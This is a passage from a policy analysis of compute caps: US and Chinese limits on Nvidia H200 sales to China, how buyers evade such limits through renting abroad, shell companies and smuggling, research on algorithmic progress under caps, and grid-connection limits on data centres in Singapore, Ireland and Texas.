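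The measures also don't limit how much compute an American company may own at home. The Diffusion Rule came closest by requiring American companies with the special status to keep at least half of their compute in the United States, but this encouraged them to build there.

China comes closer to limiting purchases by its own companies. Lawfare describes Beijing as having both approved and throttled imports of American AI chips. But an import limit covers only foreign chips, so it doesn't cap the total compute a company can buy. A company that can't get an H200 may still buy Chinese processors, and if the limit helps Chinese chipmakers find customers, it could eventually increase the country's supply.

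A government that wanted to cap its own companies' chip purchases could reuse much of the Diffusion Rule, including the limits in TPP, the counting by parent company and the six-monthly inventories. It would need a new legal power, because export licences don't cover sales between two companies in the same country. It would also need to know who already has the chips. Malaysia is moving towards collecting some of this information. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

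## What did American and Chinese limits on the H200 chip do?

For most of 2026, a Chinese company that wanted Nvidia's H200 needed permission from both the American and Chinese governments. The American government capped how many chips it would license, and the Chinese government decided on each purchase separately. The H200 is therefore the closest thing to a real test of both tools on AI chips. American officials had approved hundreds of thousands of chips by May, but probably only tens of thousands had reached mainland China by November, when Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping them.

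The American rule, the licence totals and Nvidia's revenue are on the public record. Most information about Beijing's decisions and deliveries of the chip comes from unnamed people who spoke to news organizations.

### The American rule and its 50% limit

President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that approved customers in China could buy the H200 and similar chips. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), the agency's head, Jeffrey Kessler, argued that controlled sales would strengthen American technology. The bureau wanted the conditions on sales to keep China's advanced computing from overtaking America's and to protect supplies for American buyers, but neither goal required China's build-up to slow down.

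From 15 January 2026, BIS reviewed applications case by case if the chip had a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Chips at or above either limit still faced a presumption of denial. An H200 for a Chinese company's data centre outside China, such as one in Malaysia, also faced that presumption, because the new policy covered only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau.

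The exporter also had to certify that the sale would not delay any American customer's order for its advanced chips, including newer models, or divert factory capacity from those chips. Read strictly, this condition could have blocked every sale during a shortage, as could a similar one in the AI OVERWATCH Act. But BIS approved hundreds of thousands of chips within months, so it probably read the condition more loosely. A Taiwanese factory makes the H200, but each shipment had to pass through the United States for the laboratory test. The laboratory had to be headquartered in the United States and have no financial stake in the sale.

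The 50% limit compares a product's exports to China and Macau with its American sales since launch. Let U be the aggregate TPP shipped to customers in the United States for use there, and E the aggregate TPP already exported to China and Macau. The exporter may still send:

remaining allowance = 0.5 × U − E

Suppose American customers have received a hypothetical one million H200s. Each chip has 15,824 TPP, so U is 15.8 billion TPP. Half of that is 7.9 billion TPP, or 500,000 H200s. If Nvidia has already exported 80,000, it may send another 420,000. If American customers then buy 100,000 more, the remaining allowance rises to 470,000.

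The count never resets, so the rule limits total exports over the product's life rather than per year. American customers are moving to newer chips, and once they stop buying the H200, the limit on exports to China will stop growing. A chip designed only for China has no American sales, so its limit is zero. Nvidia must give BIS its American sales total with its application but doesn't have to publish it, so outsiders can't calculate the limit.

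### What the licence records show

The January rule set no limit per buyer. In March, Bloomberg's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026) reported, citing unnamed people, that officials were considering a cap of 75,000 chips per buyer. AMD's similar MI325 chips would have counted toward the cap. Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Weighs Limiting NVIDIA H200 Chip Exports to 75,000 Units*, relaying Bloomberg's reporting, said the cap was less than half of what Alibaba and ByteDance had informally asked Nvidia for.

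The chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee made BIS's licensing data public on 19 November. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) rounds the requests to 3.4 million chips. J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026) gives the exact figure, 3,444,160, from a BIS summary dated 11 May. J News Network is a local site and the article has an automated byline, but its number agrees with the committee's. BIS therefore approved about 26% of the chips that companies had asked to sell, spread over 21 applications.

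Many of the licences were for 75,000 chips, including Nvidia's for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Mathur also lists AMD licences of about the same size for subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent and for the ride-hailing company DiDi. Together these six licences account for about 450,000 chips, just over half of the total.

ByteDance and Tencent could thus buy about 150,000 chips each, twice the limit that Bloomberg's sources had described. BIS seems to have applied the 75,000-chip limit to each supplier's sales to a company rather than to the company's total purchases, so a buyer with two suppliers could get twice the allowance. The 2025 framework had avoided this problem in its licence-free allowance by adding up purchases from all sellers.

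News reports give two limits for the H200. Goel, in *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments*, cites the Financial Times for up to 100,000 chips per company and Reuters for 75,000. The lower figure matches the Nvidia licences Mathur describes. But the BIS summary stops in May, and Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters in July that three more Chinese companies had received approval, so BIS may also have raised the limit for some buyers by August. Alternatively, the Financial Times' sources may have rounded the number or counted chips from more than one supplier. Unless a licence for 100,000 H200s emerges, 75,000 is the better-supported figure.

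The requests are a poor guide to how many chips Chinese companies would have bought. An exporter that expects officials to cut its request has a reason to ask for too much, and several distributors may apply to supply the same customer. Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that Alibaba got 75,000 of about 950,000 requested, while Tencent got everything it asked for. However, J News Network reports that Nvidia applied to send Tencent 445,000 H200s. Nvidia may have withdrawn or reduced that application, but neither account explains the difference.

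Critics also doubt how carefully officials chose the buyers. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* quotes Chris McGuire, a former American official, who found it "astonishing" that over 30% of the chips were for companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Eastland and Ford point out that only Tencent was formally on the list when BIS approved the licences. The Pentagon added the other three, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, in June. Even so, Tencent's 150,000 chips are 17% of the total.

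### Beijing's approval of each purchase

China was restricting the H200 before BIS issued its first licences. In January, Chinese customs officers reportedly had instructions to keep the chips out. Late that month, Reuters' sources said Beijing had approved about 400,000 of them for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent together, according to HotHardware's *China Shifts Stance On NVIDIA H200 Chip Imports During CEO's Visit*. The approval came with unspecified conditions. One source said the companies had not placed orders because the licences were too restrictive.

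Officials also discussed requiring companies to buy a certain number of Chinese chips with each H200, according to MPost's *China Clears Major Tech Firms To Buy Over 400K Nvidia H200 Chips* (2026). This condition would have turned an import limit into a subsidy for Chinese chipmakers, but there is no confirmation that Beijing adopted it.

The January approval did not lead to large deliveries. China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), reportedly had to approve every purchase. In May, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the H200 had not yet earned the company any revenue in China. In mid-July, Kessler told Congress that "very few" had shipped.

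By then Beijing was starting to relax its restrictions. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) relays a report that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and other developers that they could buy limited numbers but had to say how many chips they needed and why. The total was still undecided but might be fewer than 200,000. Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, adds that companies had to explain why a Chinese chip wouldn't do.

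The NDRC was applying a test of need, much as American states do with hospitals. According to the reports, staged approval was meant to protect China's chip industry, and officials released foreign chips only where domestic ones fell short. Beijing wanted companies to use the H200 for training and Chinese processors for inference, which is running a finished model to answer users. The reports don't mention any check on how a company had used its earlier chips.

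In August, the Financial Times reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s on the mainland. Together, these were about 5% of the 400,000 chips that Beijing had reportedly approved in January. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* gives 2.5%, which is one company's share.

### The chips in Hong Kong

The Chinese government wanted companies to keep most of their licensed chips off the mainland and told them they could use the chips in Hong Kong. The American rule made it hard to send the chips anywhere else outside the mainland. American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so an H200 bound for Hong Kong qualified for case-by-case review, while one bound for a Chinese company's data centre in South-East Asia did not. Hong Kong and Macau were the only places that suited both governments.

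Hong Kong's data centres did not have enough power to run the chips. Tom's Hardware calculates that a server with eight H200s draws about 10 kilowatts, so 100,000 chips would need about 125 megawatts. Nvidia reportedly had about 500,000 in stock for Chinese customers in August, which would need 625 megawatts. Hong Kong's 47 data centres have a combined capacity of about 581 megawatts, most of which presumably already serves other customers. With cooling and other overheads, the 500,000 chips would draw roughly 1,000 megawatts from the grid. A new cluster of data centres should ease the shortage, but not until 2029.

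By early November the stock had grown to about 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, according to two unnamed people cited in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report. Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 chips in the preceding months, according to one source, but Beijing had still not approved imports in large volumes. Two Chinese ministries, Nvidia and the companies did not respond to Reuters' questions.

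A rough check suggests that 600,000 is possible but high. At least 225,000 of the chips BIS had approved by May were AMD's, which leaves at most 655,000 for Nvidia. A stock of 600,000 in Hong Kong would therefore have used nearly all of Nvidia's known licences, unless BIS granted many more after May. The 50% limit would also have required Nvidia to ship at least 1.2 million H200s to American customers.

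Beijing was blocking delivery of the chips but not their production, as the Pentagon did when it refused to accept new F-35s. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, 600,000 idle chips lose about $900 million worth of computing a month. The stockpile also made Beijing's limit easy to reverse. The chips were already made, so if the NDRC had lifted the limit, Chinese companies would have had to wait only for trucks and for space in data centres on the mainland.

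### Sales of $2.4 billion, then a halt

Nvidia's results fit the reports of a late and limited opening. Sales of licensed products in China made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended in July. Nvidia told investors it assumed no revenue from data-centre chips in China for the following quarter, but in that quarter it sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper products there, or about 2% of its total revenue.

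HotHardware puts the price of an H200 at $30,000 to $40,000. If all $2.4 billion came from H200s at those prices, Nvidia sold 60,000 to 80,000 of them. That is consistent with several companies receiving 10,000 each, although some of the chips may have stayed in Hong Kong. The stock of 600,000 would have been worth $18 billion to $24 billion, so Nvidia had probably not yet booked most of it as sales.

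Kress, by then interim chief executive, announced on 17 November that Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason and, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, did not say whether the halt was permanent.

Beijing's restrictions are one likely reason Nvidia stopped shipping the chips. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told TechCrunch that China had already been refusing most deliveries, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). With hundreds of thousands of chips unsold, Nvidia had little reason to send more.

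American politics may have mattered too. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, had resigned as chief executive a week earlier in a scandal that drew attention to Nvidia's business in China. On the day of the announcement, the board set up a committee to oversee export compliance. An analyst in CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* thought the company was trying to reassure regulators, but said the reason for the halt was unknown. Neither government had publicly ordered it.

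### Which government limited deliveries?

The table separates the figures that news reports often run together.

| Stage | Number of chips | Date | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exporters' requests, Nvidia and AMD | 3,444,160 | December 2025–May 2026 | BIS data |
| American approvals, Nvidia and AMD | 879,868 | December 2025–May 2026 | BIS data |
| China's approval for three companies | about 400,000 H200s | January 2026 | Unnamed sources |
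| Total that China might allow | under 200,000 H200s | July 2026 | Unnamed sources |
| Deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent | about 20,000 H200s | August 2026 | Unnamed sources |
| Stock in Hong Kong | about 600,000 H200s | November 2026 | Unnamed sources |

The BIS data list approved orders as not shipped, but they date from May, before the reported deliveries.

On paper, the American limit was at first stricter for the largest buyers. Washington licensed 225,000 H200s for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, while Beijing had reportedly approved 400,000 for them. If Beijing had let its January approvals go ahead, Washington's cap would have determined how many chips they got.

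China held imports far below the American limit. A company with a licence for 75,000 H200s could bring only about 10,000 to the mainland, so the American cap did not limit its mainland imports. Doubling that cap would probably have sent more chips to Hong Kong but very few more to Beijing or Shanghai. If the leaked accounts are right, China's restrictions therefore caused most of the gap between licences and deliveries through October. From November, Nvidia's own decision also held down deliveries.

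American policy also mattered. The H200 was two generations behind Nvidia's newest chips, and Washington still refused to let China buy anything better. Beijing's reluctance came partly from the risk of depending on a supplier that another government could cut off. If Washington had never restricted sales, Beijing might have felt less need to protect a domestic alternative, though it had wanted its own chip industry since long before the restrictions. The two governments' effects can't be fully separated, because each was reacting to the other.

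There is also no sign that the 50% limit reduced exports. None of these reports describes BIS rejecting an application because Nvidia or AMD had reached that limit. Officials could refuse an application or approve fewer chips before either company reached it, and the 75,000-chip licences suggest that they relied on a limit per buyer instead.

### Did Chinese AI development slow?

There is fairly good evidence that Chinese developers were short of compute. The Straits Times reports that they were struggling to find enough, although American developers were too. Analysts quoted by Feng thought Beijing had allowed some H200s in to relieve a bottleneck in training. A Reuters source said that by the end of October, mainland sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier.

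The rise in price suggests that buyers wanted many more chips than they could get. But Washington was still banning H200 sales to China a year earlier, so the 2026 limits can't account for the whole rise. Growing demand for AI probably explains some of it. Buyers were also looking for compute elsewhere, and the three largest had reportedly ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia card that needed no such licence.

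The evidence that Chinese models fell behind is much weaker. Goel reports that K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, came close to the best American models, and that Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai had models of similar quality. The gap with American developers seemed to narrow while the limits were in force. DeepSeek's failure to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips shows how hard Nvidia's chips were to replace for training, but it happened in 2025, before the H200 licences.

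Chinese companies had good models in July 2026, but that doesn't show that the limits had no effect. The companies had trained those models on chips they already owned or rented, and installing a large cluster, training a model and releasing it can take many months. If a shortage of H200s in 2026 delays Chinese models, the delay may not show until 2027. Even then, researchers would need to estimate what the same companies would have achieved with more chips.

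The way Beijing rationed the chips may also have protected frontier research. In theory, 10,000 H200s could reach the EU's training threshold in about 12 days. Alibaba reportedly requested many more than that, but a delivery of that size can support a serious training run if the company reserves it for training. Serving millions of users takes far more chips in total, and Beijing was steering that work to Chinese processors. The H200 limits could therefore have restricted how widely Chinese companies offered AI services more than they slowed the development of new models.

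## How do buyers get round limits on compute?

A cap limits how many chips of a given type a particular buyer may acquire after a set date. To get round it, a company can buy before the date, order through an affiliate, use chips the rule doesn't cover, rent chips, or break the law. It can also obey the cap and get more out of the chips it has. Renting and smuggling have probably mattered most so far, since together they seem to have supplied a large part of China's compute.

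### Buying early

Suppose a company buys 2,000 chips a month and learns that a cap will limit it to 1,000 a month starting in six months. If it doubles its purchases until then, it will have 12,000 extra chips when the cap starts, enough to cover the shortfall for a year. During that year it will have more compute than if nobody had announced a cap.

Chip buyers seem to have front-loaded their purchases, buying before controls tightened, though the public figures are small. In March 2025, one Hong Kong company traded $8.7 million worth of chips in a single day. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* (2026) links this trade to the stricter American controls that followed in April. At the later price of an H200, that sum would buy fewer than 300 chips. This example is weak evidence of how much front-loading took place overall.

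A government can give buyers less time to stock up before a rule takes effect. The 2025 framework gave companies four months to prepare, while the remote-access rule took effect on 19 November 2026, four days after BIS announced it. Shipments already on their way had 30 days to arrive. But National Law Review (2026) calls the rule "long-awaited", so buyers may have stocked up anyway. Capping what a company holds, rather than what it buys, would deal with the problem better, because chips bought early would count towards the cap.

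### Splitting orders

A company that has used up its allowance can order through a subsidiary. BIS usually counts a subsidiary's purchases against its ultimate parent's allowance, which works only if the seller can find out who the parent is. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, traced three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China. According to Tom's Hardware, the largest involved shell companies and other forms of hidden ownership.

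A buyer can also split its orders between suppliers, unless someone tracks its total purchases from all of them. ByteDance and Tencent could do this with their separate Nvidia and AMD licences.

### Switching to chips outside the rule

Export rules cover chips above a certain performance, so buyers have a reason to order large numbers of weaker ones. For example, the three largest Chinese internet companies reportedly ordered more than 3 million weaker Nvidia cards. If each card did only a tenth of an H100's work, the order would equal 300,000 H100s, which is more than the 225,000 H200s Washington had licensed for the same companies.

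That comparison makes the weaker cards look better than they are. They are harder to join into a large cluster, so they suit running finished models better than training new ones. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* also reports that some buyers have adapted gaming processors for AI work, but it gives no numbers.

A cap on aggregate TPP could count every chip, however weak, but officials would then have to track gaming computers and office workstations. A more practical rule might count weaker chips only when one buyer orders thousands of them.

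### Renting abroad

Before the remote-access rule, Chinese developers rented a lot of compute in South-East Asia. In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese customers.

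Moonshot, the company behind the K3 model, may also have trained on rented chips. Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, said in the summer of 2026 that Moonshot had used high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand, according to The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*.

Figures for individual places are less reliable. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites industry and government sources who said that ByteDance leases about 90% of the computing capacity in Johor, the Malaysian state with the most data centres. But a source familiar with DayOne, a data centre operator there, said that ByteDance's TikTok accounted for less than 40% of DayOne's bookings and used ordinary processors, not AI chips. The 90% figure may be too high, or it may include a lot of computing that the chip rules don't cover.

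### The remote-access rule, step by step

Suppose an operator in Norway wants to rent 500 H100s in one of its data centres and 400 in another to a company registered in Singapore. Whoever ships the chips to Norway has to answer several questions.

The supplier first needs to know whether the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule covers indirect access, so it still applies if the customer uses a reseller. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the rule also covers a customer based elsewhere that trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one.

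If the Singapore company has a Chinese parent, the amount of compute matters next. The threshold is 12 million aggregate TPP:

first site: 500 × 15,824 = 7.9 million TPP

second site: 400 × 15,824 = 6.3 million TPP

Each site is below the threshold, but together they provide 14.2 million TPP. The supplier therefore needs a licence only if the two sites are linked into one pooled resource.

Law firms give different accounts of how to count compute when a site has several Chinese customers. Katten applies the threshold to the compute that one restricted company receives, while WilmerHale applies it to the combined access of all the restricted companies at a site. If ten unrelated Chinese companies each rented 700 H100s in one building, no licence would be needed under Katten's reading, but under WilmerHale's the total would be more than nine times the threshold. Morrison Foerster advises companies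 to raise the counting method with BIS, which is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

A supplier can't avoid the rule by not asking who owns a data centre's customers. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that "knowledge" in American export law includes awareness that something is very probable. BIS presumes a supplier has knowledge if doubts about that ownership remain unresolved.

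BIS reviews these licence applications case by case, while most direct sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies still face a presumption of denial. A company that can't buy a chip might therefore get permission to rent it.

An operator that takes on a large Chinese customer after delivery needs its own authorization, even if it bought the servers second-hand. A data centre that was already providing this much compute to a restricted company has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. At the theoretical speeds used earlier, a customer renting 10,000 H100s could do about seven times as much computation before the deadline as the EU's threshold for a large model.

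The rule exempts compute that a company uses only for a commercial recommender system, such as the software that picks the next video on a social media site. Systems that generate text, images or other content don't qualify. The supplier has to report the arrangement to BIS. According to Katten, the rule's introduction contradicts this exemption by saying that operators serving recommender systems need a licence after 90 days.

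An older test also applies. BIS maintains that suppliers already needed a licence if a restricted company would use more than half of a data centre's compute. To rent 700 H100s without a licence, a Chinese company would therefore have to share the data centre with customers using at least as many.

The separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies regardless of how the customer plans to use the chips. Suppliers must file monthly reports for the exempt American buyers. According to National Law Review, these reports must include the parties and their parent companies, the destination, the product, its TPP and the quantity. They will give BIS part of the chip inventory needed for a cap on holdings, but only for American companies in those five countries.

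### Early effects in South-East Asia

The five countries have about 7 to 9% of the world's operating data-centre capacity, according to a bank's estimate in The Business Times' *‘Chilling effect’*. Malaysia has the most at stake. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35% of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026.

Lenders and investors reacted within weeks. The Straits Times reports that DayOne and the Australian company Firmus Grid paused plans to list their shares, and that AirTrunk, another operator, postponed a $1.5 billion fundraising. A banker in Kuala Lumpur had stopped new deals and expected to wait three to six months for clarity. A former manager of a Malaysian project thought up to half of the signed future capacity in South-East Asia might never be built. A Johor state official expected delays but not widespread cancellations.

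Some of the investors who held back in November might have done so even if the law had not changed, because Nvidia's chief executive had just resigned over his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive and technology shares had fallen sharply.

Analysts in The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026) expected demand to stay strong but shift towards American customers and operators without Chinese links. If they are right, the rule will reallocate capacity much more than it reduces the total.

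### What critics say about the rule

The most serious objection is that BIS may lack the legal authority for parts of the rule. BIS used to advise that renting out computing capacity was outside its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. It then supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it power over such services, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale doubts that existing law supports every part of the rule. An operator that loses a big customer could make the same argument in court.

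BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. WilmerHale reads this as a sign of disagreement within the government. In *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Analysts in The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions* pointed to drafting errors and thought officials had rushed the rule.

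The analysts also noticed that Chinese companies can still lease data centres inside the United States. They doubted that the big American cloud companies would risk serving Chinese competitors, so this gap may matter less in practice.

BIS counts only the compute that restricted companies can use towards the threshold, so a centre with 5,000 H100s may rent 100 of them to a Chinese customer without a licence. Some critics think the threshold, which is less than half of the yearly licence-free allowance in the 2025 framework, is too low. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, overstates its reach by writing that it covers almost any AI data centre.

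The threshold could also be too generous, because it applies separately to each site or linked group of sites. In principle, a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s at each of 20 large, unconnected sites, or 14,000 in all. It couldn't combine them for a single training run without linking the sites, but it could use them to serve customers or run many small experiments. The rule therefore probably restricts large training runs more than other uses.

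### Illegal diversion

Estimates of smuggling vary widely because nobody can count undetected shipments. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total through 2025 at 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with 90% confidence. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's compute and more than thirty times the number of H200s that ByteDance and Tencent had reportedly received on the mainland by August 2026.

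The low end of that range has the strongest support because indictments and investigative reporting point to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI had to estimate how many more went undetected.

The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware has reached China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* converts this to about 1.5 million B200s or 2.1 million of the older, slower H200s. Either would be close to the top of Epoch AI's range or above it, although the SemiAnalysis figure covers a later date. SemiAnalysis has not published the number of chips behind its estimate.

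In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The gap is a reason to suspect smuggling but doesn't prove it, because two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as different ways of recording goods in transit.

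Nvidia calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket" and says recent court cases involved less than half of one per cent of its controlled products. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips would be about 3% of its count of the world's frontier chips. The two figures measure different things, because court cases include only what investigators found and prosecutors charged. Individual cases can still be large. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people over the sale of about $2.5 billion of servers to a company in South-East Asia, and alleged that $510 million of them had gone on to China.

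Jensen Huang, by then reinstated as Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee on 3 December that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. He blamed a complicated supply chain, in which Nvidia sells to computer makers that sell to data centres.

One official response is to add buyers to the Entity List, as BIS did in late November with Megaspeed and six related companies. Suppliers now need licences to sell to them, which BIS will probably refuse. According to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*, the Commerce Department had opened its inquiry in 2024, and Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. The listing came too late to affect Megaspeed's largest purchases. The company denies wrongdoing.

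Better tracking might catch diversion sooner. Congress is considering whether to require it, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing a tool to locate its chips.

### Getting more from the same hardware

Better algorithms weaken a cap even if no one acquires more chips. The compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability has been falling by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a developer held to 10,000 H100s could do two years from now what would take about 90,000 today. To hold that developer's capability constant, a regulator would have to cut the cap by about two-thirds every year.

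An uncapped rival can use better algorithms too, so a cap may keep a developer behind that rival without keeping either below a dangerous level of capability.

Caps might slow the algorithmic research itself, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) looked for evidence of this in 36 innovations used to train two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or their predecessors. For each innovation, he used the original paper to estimate how many operations the experiments took and how fast the hardware was. He then worked out how many would have fit under various caps.

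About half would have fit under a cap of eight H100s. A cap on total operations equal to what OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 language model, would also have allowed about half. The table gives some of his examples, with the hardware converted to H100s.

| Innovation | What it does | Operations (FLOP) | Hardware in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into common fragments | 9 × 10^18 | 0.02 |
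| Transformer | Basic design of most language models | 4 × 10^19 | 0.09 |
| FlashAttention | Reduces time spent moving data in memory | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2.6 |
| ZeRO | Spreads a model's training over many chips | negligible | 51 |

A cap of eight H100s would have ruled out only one of the 36 innovations, ZeRO. A limit on total operations would not have stopped ZeRO, because its development needed very few operations but many chips at once. A quarter of the innovations used a negligible number of operations. The experiments behind the Transformer, probably the most important of the 36, would take one H100 about 11 hours at its theoretical maximum speed.

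Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls probably won't slow it in rival states, which already have enough hardware. He expects caps to matter more over time. Among innovations that needed substantial computing, the number of operations used grew about 2.5 times a year, and hardware speed roughly doubled. If those trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s. That is slightly more than the remote-access threshold, but a Chinese developer could run the experiment on chips in China.

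His method is biased in both directions. Published papers leave out failed experiments, and a small trial may need a much larger one to confirm it, so the real research probably took far more compute than he counted. But researchers with less compute would have used it more carefully or looked for ideas that needed less of it.

Barnett also gives each innovation equal weight. If the half that a cap ruled out had produced most of the gains, the cap would have slowed progress considerably. He studied only open models, and only their pre-training, the first and longest stage of building a language model. Much recent progress has come from later stages such as reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a program rewards good results. Research on those stages may need more or less compute than research on pre-training.

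The strong Chinese models of 2026 aren't a clear test of his conclusion, even though their developers faced limits on hardware. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told AFP that Chinese developers were still training on cutting-edge Nvidia chips. As long as they can rent or smuggle those chips, their success doesn't show how far better algorithms can make up for missing hardware.

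## Can limits on electricity for data centres slow purchases at home?

A shortage of electricity can limit how many chips a company installs in its own country, which American export rules don't do. A large data centre needs permission to connect to the grid, and its chips can't run without power. Governments have delayed some projects by restricting connections, but developers have moved others abroad or built their own power plants. There is little evidence so far that anyone has bought fewer chips in total.

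### From megawatts to chips

An H200 draws about 1.25 kilowatts, counting its share of the server. Cooling and electrical losses add perhaps 20% in an efficient building, so each installed chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts. The number of chips that a connection can support is then:

chips = megawatts × 1,000 ÷ 1.5

A 100-megawatt connection can power about 67,000 H200s if the site runs nothing else. The earlier, rounder figure of one kilowatt per chip would give 100,000.

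Grid operators can release this capacity in phases. Energy Central's *As data centers jostle to get on Texas' grid, ERCOT promises new rules* gives the example of a developer that asks for 500 megawatts by 2028. The operator offers 100 megawatts now and the rest after it upgrades the transmission lines. The developer can run 67,000 H200s at first and about 333,000 eventually, so it has good reason to spread its purchases over the same period. It might still buy early and store the chips, as happened with the H200s in Hong Kong.

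A phased connection is a form of staged approval. In the Texas example, the second phase depends on the transmission lines, not on how the developer used its first 100 megawatts. A government could attach other conditions to the second phase.

### Singapore and Johor

Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019. Its existing data centres were using about 7% of the country's electricity, and the island has little spare land or renewable power. Those data centres kept running, but for about three years companies had almost no way to add a new site.

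The government then replaced the pause with a cap and a competition. In 2023 it awarded about 80 megawatts to four winners: Equinix, GDS, Microsoft and a partnership of AirTrunk and ByteDance. Officials chose them for their energy efficiency and their expected contribution to Singapore's economy. The full 80 megawatts could run about 53,000 H200s.

Meanwhile, developers built in Johor, across the strait in Malaysia. Johor had about 10 megawatts of data-centre capacity in 2021. By 2024 it had well over 1,000, counting projects still planned or under construction. Singapore's pause can't explain all the growth, because Johor also offered cheap land and power, and demand for computing was rising everywhere. But the timing and the short distance make it likely that a good part of the growth was displaced from Singapore. The pause reduced building in Singapore but did not clearly reduce it across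 the region.

### Ireland: bring your own power

In November 2021 Ireland's energy regulator told the grid companies to judge each new data centre by its location, its ability to generate its own electricity and its willingness to use less when the grid was short of power. EirGrid, which runs the transmission network, then indicated it was unlikely to offer new connections around Dublin until about 2028.

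Data centres' electricity use kept rising anyway, from 14% of the country's metered consumption in 2021 to 22% in 2024. Many operators already had connection agreements for more power than they were using, and they kept adding servers to their buildings. A limit on new connections can therefore take years to affect chip purchases. Some developers that couldn't get a grid connection applied to the gas network instead, to generate electricity on site.

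The regulator revised its policy in December 2025. A new data centre must now provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, to match the capacity it requests. After a transition period, it must also meet 80% of its yearly electricity demand from new renewable sources in Ireland. These conditions work more like a price than a quantity limit, since a company can connect if it can afford the generators, batteries and wind farms.

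### Texas: a pause with exemptions

By the summer of 2026, large users had asked the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the state's main grid, for 474 gigawatts, about 90% of it for data centres. *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (Casper, 2026) compares the total with the grid's record peak demand of 91 gigawatts. If the data centres held only H200 chips, their share would power about 285 million of them, or 14 times Epoch AI's count of the world's frontier AI chips.

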